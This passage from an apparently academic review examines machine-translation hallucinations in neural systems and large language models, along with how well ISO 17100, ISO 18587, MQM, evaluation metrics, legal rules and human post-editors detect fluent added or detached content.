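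Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested this explanation with minimum risk training, which lets a system learn from its own complete outputs. Xu and colleagues report that this training reduced hallucinations on text unlike the training data. The result supports the explanation, but the training may also have helped for other reasons.

Unfamiliar text can itself cause hallucinations, as Müller and colleagues' experiment with medical training data showed. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) trained an English-German system mainly for news and flagged any translation that shared almost no words or word pairs with a human one. The test flagged 6% of legal sentences, 8% of sentences from TED talks, 34% of subtitles and 43% of sentences about information technology. The higher figures are probably overestimates, because a correct translation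 of a very short sentence can easily differ enough from the human one to be flagged.

To find where in the network the errors start, Yan and colleagues also used its internal representations to predict the words of the human translation. At the first stage, before the network combines information from different words, the predictions were 39% accurate for the TED talks as a whole but 29% for the flagged sentences. They conclude that poor representation of individual words is an important cause. But they had selected the flagged sentences for their low overlap with the human translations, then measured accuracy against those same translations, so some gap was to be expected.

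Voita and colleagues (2021) suggested that a system hallucinates when it relies too little on the source and too much on the words already written. Xu and colleagues tested this by dividing the influence on each output word between the source words and the earlier output words, so that the shares add up to 1. Contrary to the hypothesis, the source's total share was about 0.1 higher in hallucinations than in good translations.

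In hallucinations, most of the source's influence on the output came from a few words, usually near the start of the sentence. It stayed on those words from one step to the next, whereas in a good translation it shifts as the output proceeds. The network seems to keep relying on one part of the source, which would fit the hotel sentence that kept only "Stockholm".

Xu and colleagues measured these patterns in hallucinations they had provoked with misspellings, capital letters and extra words. The finding probably applies more widely, because a detector that uses the same patterns also detected naturally occurring hallucinations. The finding counts against the simplest exposure-bias explanation, in which the system stops using the source, but exposure bias may still help explain why a system does not recover after a bad start.

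### Refusals, comments and the wrong language

Large language models can do many tasks besides translation, and when asked to translate, they sometimes do one of those instead. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) described this early on in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, which covered 100 translation directions. Vasileva and Sim (2026) report in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* that the study's main finding on this point was that the language models' hallucinations differed in kind from those of conventional systems and consisted mostly of output in the wrong language, excess text and failed attempts to translate.

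Vasileva and Sim work at Language Weaver, a machine translation provider, and base their account on problems in commercial use. They call any output that goes beyond the source "overgeneration" and distinguish four kinds.

| Kind | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Words or symbols repeated to an extreme | The Italian word *aspetta* ("wait") over and over |
| Detached | All or nearly all of the content is absent from the source | An apology for not translating a sentence |
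| Partially detached | A translation plus a chunk of extra text | "Translation into Italian:" before the translation |
| Minimally detached | A largely correct translation with a few extra words | "North Korea" in a sentence that names no country |

The refusals usually involved vulgar language, threats or copyrighted material. One user had sworn about being unable to open a file, and the model offered to translate a more polite version. In another case, where the source was just "1/3", the model wrote in English that a fraction needs no translation, but then offered a Japanese version.

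In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace some of these failures to the moment a model begins the task. They studied Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google, and isolated 45 internal features that are active when a prompt asks for a translation and influence the model in a consistent direction. When they switched off the most consistent features in one layer, the hallucination rate rose by 48 percentage points. When they amplified a single feature, the rate for English-Chinese translation fell from 19% to 10%.

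Without any intervention, the model's hallucination rate ranged from 19% for translation into Chinese to 42% for translation into Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the rates for neural systems, because Wu and colleagues also count empty output, refusals and text in the wrong language as hallucinations. But the experiment points to a cause specific to general-purpose language models, which may never start translating, rather than losing their connection to the source partway through a sentence as neural translation systems can.

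Refusals and comments are easy to spot, since anyone who reads a Japanese document would notice an English apology in the middle of it, so they are mainly a risk when software publishes translations that nobody has read.

### Small additions and explicitation

Additions of a few words are much harder to judge. In Vasileva and Sim's example, the English source warns about "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation adds that the programme is North Korea's. The addition is accurate, and may help the reader, if the preceding text is about North Korea, but it names the wrong country if that text is about Iran. A reviewer who compares only the two sentences cannot tell which country is meant.

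Some additions in their English-Italian examples are a single word. A view of the sea became a "breathtaking" view, and a large colour screen became "large and bright". Both words suit an advertisement, but "bright" also makes a claim about the product that the seller never made. A human translator in a hurry might add either word, so some of the least visible errors in LLM translation are also among the most human-like.

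Good translators also add words on purpose. Explicitation is a legitimate addition that spells out what the source implies. Vasileva and Sim give several examples from newer models translating into Italian:

- "NSW government architect" became the architect of the government of New South Wales.
- "Biden's DOJ" became Biden's Department of Justice.
- "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

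Additions differ in whether the source supports them. The source supports expanding "NSW" to "New South Wales", but it doesn't support calling a large screen bright. "Al's" is less clear, because it implies a place connected with Al but could mean a shop, a bar or his home. Vasileva and Sim consider "shop" correct, and a reviewer would need the rest of the text to confirm it. Reviewers would make some translations worse if they deleted every addition, but would let invented facts through if they accepted every plausible one.

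The frequency of small additions is uncertain. Vasileva and Sim found 22 overgenerations in 197 English-Italian segments, or 11%. Translators had left comments on these segments, so 11% is not an estimate for unselected text either. The translations also date from 2023.

### Where these errors are rare and where they remain common

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, give rates of severe hallucination that are closer to natural ones. They translated nearly half a million randomly chosen English news sentences into five languages using both NLLB-3.3B, a multilingual neural translation system, and ALMA-7B-R, a language model further trained for translation. An automatic detector flagged outputs whose meaning was very far from that of the source.

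| From English into | NLLB-3.3B, flagged per 10,000 | ALMA-7B-R, flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 15 | 0.8 |
| Czech | 10 | 4 |
| Russian | 5 | 4 |
| Icelandic | 31 | 8 |
| Chinese | 810 | 46 |

The language model did better in every language, by a large margin in Chinese and German and a small one in Russian. On average, 1.74% of the neural system's translations were flagged, compared with 0.13% of the language model's, and Chinese accounts for most of that difference.

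These rates depend on where the researchers set the detector's threshold. At the main setting, native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese outputs they checked and 87% of the German ones. A looser setting raised the language model's average rate from 0.13% to 1.07%, presumably by including many milder errors. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of the language model's flagged outputs were oscillatory, so a reader would have noticed most of them. Further training on examples of its own hallucinations cut the model's average rate to 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

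The hallucinations were hard to predict from the source. Of nearly 2,200 English sentences that the language model failed to translate into Chinese, no more than 17 also failed in any one of the other languages. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made failure more likely in some languages but not in others.

Hallucinations remain common in languages with little training data. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. Four people rated the same 42 translations by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and found critical errors in 38% to 60% of them, compared with 0% to 2% for Hindi. Critical errors include any misleading or incomprehensible translation, but the researchers found hallucinations prevalent in the Dinka output.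 They tested mostly smaller or older models and turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4, so stronger set-ups may do better.

The models often produced no translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62% of the sentences from Dinka, often with an explanation that its knowledge of the language was unreliable. Such admissions, which Schneier and Sanders found missing from language models, are more useful to a reviewer than an invented sentence. But the model did not refuse the other 38%, although its knowledge of Dinka was the same. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was supposed to translate into Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, both Gemini and GPT-5.4 wrote in Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script.

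OpenAI's content filters also blocked more than a quarter of the translations from Lingala, a major language of Central Africa. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters had misfired or the models had turned medical text into offensive text. The second explanation is possible, because some of the translations they received were violent or racist.

The weakest translations were often absurd enough to make a reader suspicious. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about limits on surveillance as a statement that people have ten fingers and ten toes. In Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o translated "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray."

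Other errors were believable. One Dinka sentence says that the World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls against COVID-19. Gemini translated it as saying that the organisation had not yet approved masks. Gemini's translations from Fulfulde were better overall, but it turned a sentence about common measures of mortality into "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." GPT-5.4 translated Oromo better still, but it changed a study of pigs, ducks and chickens to one of sheep, donkeys and chickens.

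## What translation review protocols check

Fluent additions and sentences detached from the source are hard for reviewers to notice unless they read the source. Whether a review protocol catches these errors therefore depends partly on who reads the source, at which step they read it, and whether their instructions mention added content.

### Revision under ISO 17100

ISO 17100 is the main international standard for translation services, and translation companies can be certified under it. Barros (2017) paraphrases its production steps in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*. The last column of the table below shows how these steps apply to the errors described so far.

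| Step after translation | Who does it | What they read | Would it catch an addition or a detached sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | The translator | The whole translation | Possibly, since the translator already knows the source |
| Revision | A second person | The translation against the source | Yes, if the comparison is careful |
| Review (optional) | A subject specialist | The translation only | Only if the content looks wrong to a specialist |
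| Proofreading (optional) | A proofreader | The translation only | Only if the content looks out of place |
| Final verification | The project manager | The project against its specifications | Probably not |

The first check requires translators to look for problems of meaning, grammar and spelling, and for "omissions and other errors". It does not mention additions, which suggests that its drafters did not have them in mind. Mossop, Hong and Teixeira, in *Self-Revision*, consider one full re-reading of the translation alone the minimum, with a comparison against the source if time permits. This is reasonable for human translators, who have just read the source and would probably notice if they had written an unrelated sentence. It is much less reasonable for a machine draft, whose first reader may not have read the source.

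Revision is the only compulsory step in which a second person compares the translation with the source text, so protocols rely mainly on it to catch errors of meaning. Not every organisation applies it to every text. Barros found that the United Nations translation services in New York had a second person revise only the work of junior translators.

Some guidelines are more explicit about additions. The *Community Translation Revision Guidelines* (2024) from AUSIT, the Australian professional body for translators and interpreters, tell revisers to compare the translation with the source and look for "unjustified omissions/additions". The word "unjustified" is useful because it allows explicitation.

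The order in which revisers read the two texts may also matter. According to Ipsen and Dam's *Translation Revision* (2016), most handbooks recommend starting with the translation. One reason is that the source's wording can distort a reviser's sense of what reads well. Ipsen and Dam gave nine translation students and recent graduates a 514-word Danish translation of a Spanish mobile phone advertisement, with 45 errors. Those who looked at the source first detected the fewest errors. Nine people are too few to settle the question, but there is also a logical reason to expect the order to affect whether revisers notice additions. A reviser who looks for the basis of each translated phrase in the source should notice an addition, while one who looks for the counterpart of each source phrase in the translation is better placed to notice an omission.

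There is better evidence that revisers should compare the translation with the source at all. Ipsen and Dam report that, of the four procedures Robert and Waes (2014) tested, reading the translation alone gave worse results than the three that included a comparison, and was not significantly faster than a single comparative reading. These were human translations, in which bad grammar or an odd phrase often accompanies an error of meaning. The disadvantage of reading the translation alone should be greater when the mistranslated sentences are fluent.

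### Post-editing under ISO 18587

ISO 17100 does not cover machine output that a person then corrects (ISO, 2015). ISO 18587 covers this work, called post-editing. Full post-editing makes the result comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing makes it merely comprehensible (ISO, 2017). The post-editor handles three texts: the source, the machine output and the final translation.

*Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* (2020), by Nunziatini and Marg of the large translation company Welocalize, compares this standard with other guidelines. It shows that under ISO 18587, post-editors should make sure that no information has been added or omitted, even in light post-editing. As written, the standard therefore deals with fluent additions more directly than ISO 17100 does. A post-editor following it should delete "breathtaking" from the description of the sea view and replace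 the sentence about hotel staff.

Two other features of the standard make this less likely. Post-editors must use as much of the machine output as possible, which gives them a reason to keep an extra word that looks harmless. The standard also requires only some process to confirm that the final text meets the specifications, not revision by a second person. If the post-editor misses an addition, nobody else has to read the source. Nunziatini and Marg note that many clients still pay for a separate revision, and that other rules can require one in fields such as patents, finance and the life sciences.

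ISO 18587 also requires post-editors to have "a basic understanding of common errors that an MT system makes". Yamada, who quotes this clause in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, considers it hard to satisfy because different engines make different errors and change quickly. The standard appeared in 2017, just as neural systems were replacing statistical ones, so a post-editor could have met the requirement with knowledge that was already going out of date.

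The word "common" is also a problem, because detached hallucinations are rare. A post-editor could know an engine's ten most frequent mistakes and still have no reason to expect a detached hallucination.

Welocalize's practice is more specific than the standard. Before a project begins, the company tells post-editors which engine it is using, what that engine's known weaknesses are, and where neural systems generally struggle. This should help if the company's information is current. Welocalize also measures how much post-editors change and looks more closely at texts with unusually few changes. This can identify someone who has barely edited the output, but not someone who missed one invented adjective, because deleting a single word hardly affects the measure.

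Both standards are under revision. The 2015 edition of ISO 17100, amended in 2017, is still current, and ISO lists a second edition for which a working group has prepared a draft. Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* describes a dispute over whether post-editing should count as revision or as a first, unrevised translation. If it counts as revision, only one person has to compare the text with its source, but if it counts as translation, a second person must do so too.

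The revision of ISO 18587 is further along. The German standards body, DIN (2026), published the draft for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Its new title refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, explains that the drafters wanted a term that includes generative AI and large language models. DIN's contents list gives revision its own heading, after post-editing, and includes annexes on large language models and automatic quality estimation. Crossley also says the draft puts more emphasis on risk assessment and adds guidance on whether a text is suitable for machine translation. For a language that the software translates as badly as Dinka, that guidance could prevent more harm than any later check.

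### Checklists and MQM

Translation companies and their clients also grade finished translations by counting errors. The older checklists fit the mistakes of human translators and early software. SAE J2450, which the Society of Automotive Engineers introduced in 2001 for vehicle service information, has seven categories: wrong terms, syntax, omissions, word structure or agreement, spelling, punctuation and miscellaneous errors. It has no category for additions, so an evaluator would probably have to count an invented instruction as a miscellaneous error, which adds 3 penalty points when serious, compared with 5 for a serious wrong term.

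The LISA QA Model, a broader checklist from the Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), did list additions under accuracy. The last version of the model dates from 2006, and the association closed in 2011. An evaluator who compared the texts under either checklist could notice a detached sentence, but neither has a category that describes one.

MQM, the scheme that Freitag and colleagues used, has largely taken over this role. It is a catalogue of error types from which each user selects. Lommel (2014) describes more than 80 types, of which any one task should need only a fraction. One of them is addition, defined as content in the translation that is not in the source. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024) explains that a smaller standard selection, MQM Core, grew out of an industry subset. But a 2018 draft from the W3C, the organisation that develops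 web standards, allows a valid MQM scorecard to have only two categories, accuracy and fluency. An evaluator using that scorecard would still penalise an addition, but the client could not tell from the results whether additions were becoming more common.

MQM does require the source, since the W3C specification states that an evaluator can assess accuracy only by considering how the translation relates to it. A careful evaluator should therefore mark both "breathtaking" and the sentence about hotel staff. How to label them is less clear. "Breathtaking" is an addition, but "Al's shop" for "Al's" could be a legitimate explicitation or an over-translation, which is a translation more specific than its source. Some versions of MQM have a separate label for over-translation.

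A detached sentence does not fit the error categories well. Under Freitag and colleagues' weights, an evaluator could mark it as one major mistranslation (5 penalty points), a major addition plus a major omission (10 points), or a segment whose errors cannot be separated (25 points). Anyone comparing scores across projects would therefore need to know which rule the evaluators followed.

W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error by its type, severity and root cause. None of these records whether a reader could notice the error without seeing the source text, although knowing this would help a manager decide what kind of review the next text needs. A W3C group is now updating MQM to reflect the effects of generative AI.

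MQM is also used to measure quality, often after the review. At Welocalize, a linguist marks the errors in a post-edited text or a sample of it, and the text passes or fails based on the total. The minimum hallucination rate in Guerreiro and colleagues' data is one sentence in 4,400. At that rate, a random sample of 100 sentences has about a 2% chance of including a hallucination, so even a perfect evaluator would usually pass the text without seeing one.

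### The human-parity claim of 2018

Researchers who compare translation systems have had a similar problem with their own protocols. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its Chinese-English system had matched human translators on news. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) describe the test in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual crowd workers saw one source sentence and one translation at a time and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations, and their best systems met that definition.

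*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) repeated the comparison with professional translators, who chose between Microsoft's output and a human translation of the same text without knowing which was which. The translators judged some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole documents. They saw the source text when judging adequacy but not when judging fluency.

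| Judgement | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 50% |

The remaining judgements were ties. The difference in adequacy for single sentences was not significant, so the professionals broadly agreed with Microsoft's crowd workers there. The result changed when the professionals read whole documents. In one article, the system translated the name of one WeChat service in several ways, one of which attributed it to Twitter. Each version might seem acceptable on its own, but a reader of the whole article would not know that they all referred to the same service.

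*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified another weakness in Microsoft's evaluation. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and is easier to translate back into English. Evaluators ranked the human translations significantly above Microsoft's for sentences originally written in Chinese, but found no significant difference for those originally written in English. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-professionals did.

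Microsoft's test was close to normal practice at the time. Scoring isolated sentences had worked well enough when most machine translations contained obvious errors within sentences. As those errors became rare, more of the remaining differences between human and machine translations were in consistency between sentences and subtler errors of meaning, which the test detected poorly. A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that two translations are equally good or that the evaluators could not see how they differed.

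Freitag and colleagues' 2021 study shows that the choice of evaluators can change how translations rank. They compared MQM annotations by professionals with WMT's scores for the same 2020 translations, which came largely from crowd workers. For English to German, the professionals ranked all three human translations above all seven machine ones. WMT's scores ranked one of those human translations last of the ten. It was a deliberately free paraphrase, so the raters may have penalised it for departing from the source's wording. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowd workers' scores did. The study covered systems from 2018 and 2020, so it provides little evidence about whether current models match human translators.

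WMT switched to Error Span Annotation in 2024 and used it again for most language pairs in 2025. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) designed the method as a cheaper alternative to MQM. An annotator reads the source and the translation, marks each error as minor or major, and gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. The annotator can mark a fluent addition or a detached sentence but does not record the type of error. The results can therefore show that one system is better than another, but not whether its errors have shifted from omissions to additions.

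### Evaluation without the source

For several years, WMT's raters of translations into English did not see the source text. They compared the output with a human translation, called a reference, so they needed to know only English. Many automatic metrics work the same way. In August 2026, Gain and colleagues argued that this does not count as evaluating translation.

They argue that adequacy depends on the source's meaning, and a reference is only one person's version of that meaning. In their example about Ravi and Mohan, the reference might attribute the proposal to Mohan. A system that correctly left the question open would then lose points for differing from the reference, while one that made the same unsupported choice would gain points. Martindale and colleagues' measure failed to detect the missing crows for a similar reason.

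Some newer metrics use both the source and a reference, but Gain and colleagues doubted that the source influenced the scores much. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. If a metric mainly measures faithfulness to the source, a wrong source should lower the score more than a wrong reference.

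| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

COMET's score barely changed when the translation was unrelated to the source. The other two metrics responded strongly to a wrong source, although a wrong reference had a larger effect on average. For translations out of English, MetricX was about equally sensitive to wrong sources and wrong references.

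This does not mean that COMET would give a real hallucination 0.84, because a hallucination would normally disagree with the reference as well, and COMET responds strongly to that. The experiment mainly shows a risk of misjudging errors that the output shares with the reference, and correct translations that differ from it. However, Gain and colleagues acknowledge that metrics without a reference often agree less well with human judgements. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that references consistently improved evaluation by large language models, while the source text sometimes made it worse.

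The conclusion that the source should take priority over the reference still seems right, because a reference can misstate the source's meaning. The reference can serve as extra evidence. This dispute matters most to people who rank systems on test sets. A post-editor rarely has a reference, so a protocol that omits the source usually leaves them with only the translation to judge.

### What the law requires

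United States law requires human review of some machine translation in health care. The rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the current wording in 2024. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

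The translator must be proficient in both languages, so the reviewer should at least be able to catch a fluent addition or a detached sentence. But the rule does not require the reviewer to compare every sentence with the source, and it sets no standard for how many errors the review must catch. A hospital could have a qualified translator read only the Spanish version of its discharge instructions and argue that this counted as a review, even though the translator might miss an invented dose.

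Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is broader but less direct. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Approving a fluent translation without comparing it to the source would be a good example of that bias, but the article does not prescribe this comparison or any other specific check.

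Most translation software will probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. Its recitals, which explain the legal text, give the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that may not count as high-risk even in a sensitive area. The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as those in asylum or employment decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

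## What reviewers miss in fluent machine output

Reviewers miss errors even when a protocol requires them to compare every sentence with its source. Yamada tested how many errors students correct in statistical and neural machine translation. In 2014, 43 students at Japanese universities corrected Google's statistical translation of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, 28 students with similar English proficiency corrected Google's neural translation of the same passage. The 2017 group worked at home, with the English and Japanese side by side. The counts below cover only major errors.

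| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Corrected, average per student | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Remaining, average per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Correction rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Range among students | 41–93% | 40–90% |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft, but it had only a third as many major errors to begin with, so fewer than half as many remained. Readers relying on the finished text would have been better off with the neural version.

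The gap between the correction rates depends on very few errors. The neural draft contained only 10, so each accounts for 10 percentage points of its correction rate, about the size of the whole gap. If the draft had contained one fewer error that nobody corrected, the rate would have been 76%. The experiment also used a single text and two separate groups of students. Yamada calls the neural correction rate poorer in the abstract but writes in the conclusion that the difference was not significant.

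More than half of the errors that remained in the neural version were in two of the text's 26 segments. In one, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer". The Japanese translation says he moved to NeXT, and most students left the error in place. The other segment says Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the system translated as "became a member". Yamada says in one place that few students noticed this error and in another that most did. Students edited this sentence more than the average one, so many probably saw a problem but could not fix it. Some changed it to say that Jobs had invested money.

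The same two segments also gave the most trouble in the statistical version. The neural system had removed errors elsewhere, many of them easy to correct, but left the ones in these segments. That alone could lower the correction rate, even if the students paid as much attention as before. The students rated the two tasks as about equally demanding, at 75% and 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, although they changed significantly less of the neural text.

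### Human-like errors and unfamiliar ones

Yamada attributes the lower correction rate to the neural system's errors resembling human ones. When the students translated other passages themselves, 42% of their errors were mistranslations. The neural system made a similar mix of errors, but with more in terminology. The statistical system more often left words untranslated, translated too literally or chose the wrong particle, and people notice such errors easily. On this account, students review statistical output better than neural output because the statistical system's errors are less like their own.

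This seems to contradict Schneier and Sanders, who worry that safeguards fail when errors don't resemble human ones. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) similarly argues that the problem with AI's uneven abilities is the "failure type" as well as the failure itself, and that people's intuitions about how AI will perform from task to task are badly wrong.

The two views conflict less if we separate an error's kind, its location and how visible it is. In the neural output, Yamada's students missed errors that a student could easily have made. The most-missed error was in a long sentence, where a reviewer would expect trouble. These errors were hard to catch because nothing in the Japanese looked wrong. The errors in the statistical output were less like human errors, and students corrected most of them. These results suggest that an error's visibility matters more than its kind.

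How easily an error is noticed also depends on the reviewer. The students had the English in front of them, but that didn't help if they didn't know what "turned to" meant there. Yamada points out that neural systems could score 900 or more on the TOEIC, a test of English, while these students averaged about 800. A reviewer with better English would probably have caught the error. Reviewers are therefore likely to miss the system's mistakes when those mistakes match gaps in their own knowledge, which may have little to do with how people in general make mistakes.

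The experiment cannot show that unfamiliar errors are harmless. Yamada reports no sentence as detached from its source as the one about the Stockholm hotel, so the students were not tested on that kind of error.

Reviewers also missed errors of meaning in statistical output. In *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, Picinini and Ueffing examined about 15,000 words of eBay product descriptions that a statistical system had translated from English into Portuguese. A post-editor corrected the output, and a second expert then corrected the post-edited text. The post-editor had accepted about 18 machine errors per 1,000 words, not counting a stretch where the post-editing was plainly incomplete.

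Many of these errors look like ones Yamada's students might have missed. The system translated "neck pain" as "throat pain", and "the bar", meaning lawyers, as a place to drink. It also turned "veteran musicians, DJs and public speakers" into a list in which only the musicians were veterans. The study followed one post-editor and did not count the errors the editor corrected, so it gives no detection rate. But it shows that plausible errors could escape review even before neural systems became standard.

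Recent evidence from outside translation suggests that language models' errors may be more like human errors than critics assume. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared wrong answers by people and language models on 56 grid-based reasoning tasks that both sometimes failed. Another language model sorted the errors into seven cognitive categories, and the proportions in each were similar for people and models. People and models can make the same kinds of errors on different items, so we can infer little from this about where each will go wrong. But if translation is similar, Yamada's worry about shared weaknesses will become more relevant as systems improve.

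### What readers believe without the source

Some reviewers, including the subject specialists and proofreaders in the optional steps of ISO 17100, never see the source and have to judge from the translation alone whether it is likely to be accurate. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why fluency influences that judgement. In everyday communication, fluent speakers tend to be competent and know their subject, so listeners reasonably treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. A language model can produce equally fluent text whether or not the content is correct.

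In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) measured how closely belief follows fluency. They asked 63 salaried translators to judge neural translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. The translators first rated each segment's fluency and believability (how likely its meaning was to match the original) without seeing the source. They then saw the source and rated adequacy.

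Of the fluent segments, 93.1% were also believable, compared with 10.1% of the segments that were not fluent. The exceptions show that readers use content as well as grammar. "We need a human body. We should eat it." is fluent, but the translators did not believe it. They did find "'Putnik' was an interactive film" believable, although the speaker had said that the negative of a film called *Sputnik* was downtown and had escaped a fire.

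A segment counted as fluent, believable or adequate if it scored above the translators' own averages, so roughly half the segments had to fail each test, however good the system was. The percentages therefore show how the three qualities relate to one another, but not how often a typical user would be misled.

The study's figure of 22.2% for believable but inadequate output is also unclear. In the table it seems to be a share of all segments, but in the text it is a share of the inadequate ones. The text is probably right, because it also says that most inadequate translations were not believable. If the Arabic figure of 25.9% were a share of all segments, about 64% of the inadequate Arabic translations would have been believable. If the text is right, about 11% of all segments were both believable and inadequate.

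The Arabic system had the highest BLEU score of the three, and its inadequate translations were the most often believable. Martindale and colleagues suggest that more training data may improve translation overall while making the remaining errors more convincing. The pattern was not consistent, because the weakest system, Korean, had the second-highest share of believable inadequate translations.

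A believable error can have serious consequences when nobody checks the source. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The officers had not consulted an Arabic speaker.

### How professionals perform

Professionals can correct neural output well. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) gave 15 professional post-editors 99 segments of English news, legal, audit and technical text. The segments came with a Czech draft from one of 13 neural systems or, for comparison, with a human translation or no draft. A second group of 17 professionals then revised the results and rated the severity of the remaining errors from 0 to 3.

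| Text given to the second group | Average error severity per sentence |
|---|---|
| Output of one strong neural system, not post-edited | 0.83 |
| Output of the same system, post-edited | 0.28 |
| Existing human translation, not post-edited | 0.59 |
| New human translation, made without a draft | 0.61 |

Post-editing cut the severity of the errors that the second group could see in this system's output by about two thirds. The post-edited text also had less severe errors than the new human translations. Across all the systems, Zouhar and colleagues found no significant link between draft quality and the errors marked in the final text. The second group made few changes to post-edited text, which suggests that the first group had resolved most problems.

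These results are encouraging, but the figures would not include errors that both groups missed. Two readers in a row are most likely to miss errors of meaning in sentences that read fluently.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* gives a less favourable picture. Two groups corrected neural translations of research abstracts about language technology from English into French. One group, called "Translators", had four members, including students and academics, and not all were professional translators. The other had 16 specialists in language technology. Annotators compared the two groups' work on 24 abstracts.

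| Action on incorrect machine output | Translators | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
| Changed it, but wrongly | 33 (9%) | 30 (8%) |
| Left it unchanged | 131 (37%) | 68 (19%) |

The article's figures for errors left unchanged are lower, at 30% and 14%, because they are shares of all the cases the annotators recorded, including changes to output that was already correct. The share of incorrect output left unchanged is more useful for judging a review.

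The article reports that one difference between the groups was not statistically significant, apparently the number of errors they introduced into correct output (26 and 33). It gives no test results for the others. If every error were independent, chance would very rarely produce a gap as wide as 37% against 19%. But there were only four translators, so one or two of them could account for much of the gap. All the critical errors that remained were in a single text from one translator.

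The specialists also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers encouraged them to work on their own papers. They knew what each sentence was supposed to mean and which French terms their field used. Terminology accounted for 36% to 46% of each system's errors, and a wrong technical term can look natural to an outsider. As with "turned to", whether reviewers could see an error depended partly on what they knew. Habit may also have contributed, since translators learn to make only necessary changes when post-editing.

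Both studies used dedicated neural systems. For LLM translation, Vasileva and Sim report that translators confirmed additions that automatic quality estimation had missed, so translators catch some of these errors. Vasileva and Sim expect fabricated content to be harder to notice when it is short and fits the context, as "breathtaking" does in a description of a sea view. Because translators' comments include only the additions they noticed, measuring a detection rate would require a test with known errors.

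### Rare errors

As systems improve, post-editors see fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which people look at a series of images and report whether each contains a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

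At those rates, people would still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare. In 1,000 images, they would miss 3 of 10 targets when targets are rare, compared with 35 of 500 when they are common. Similarly, a better translation system could make reviewers a less useful safeguard, because they would be more likely to miss each remaining error, while still leaving fewer errors in the finished text.

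*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempted remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms.

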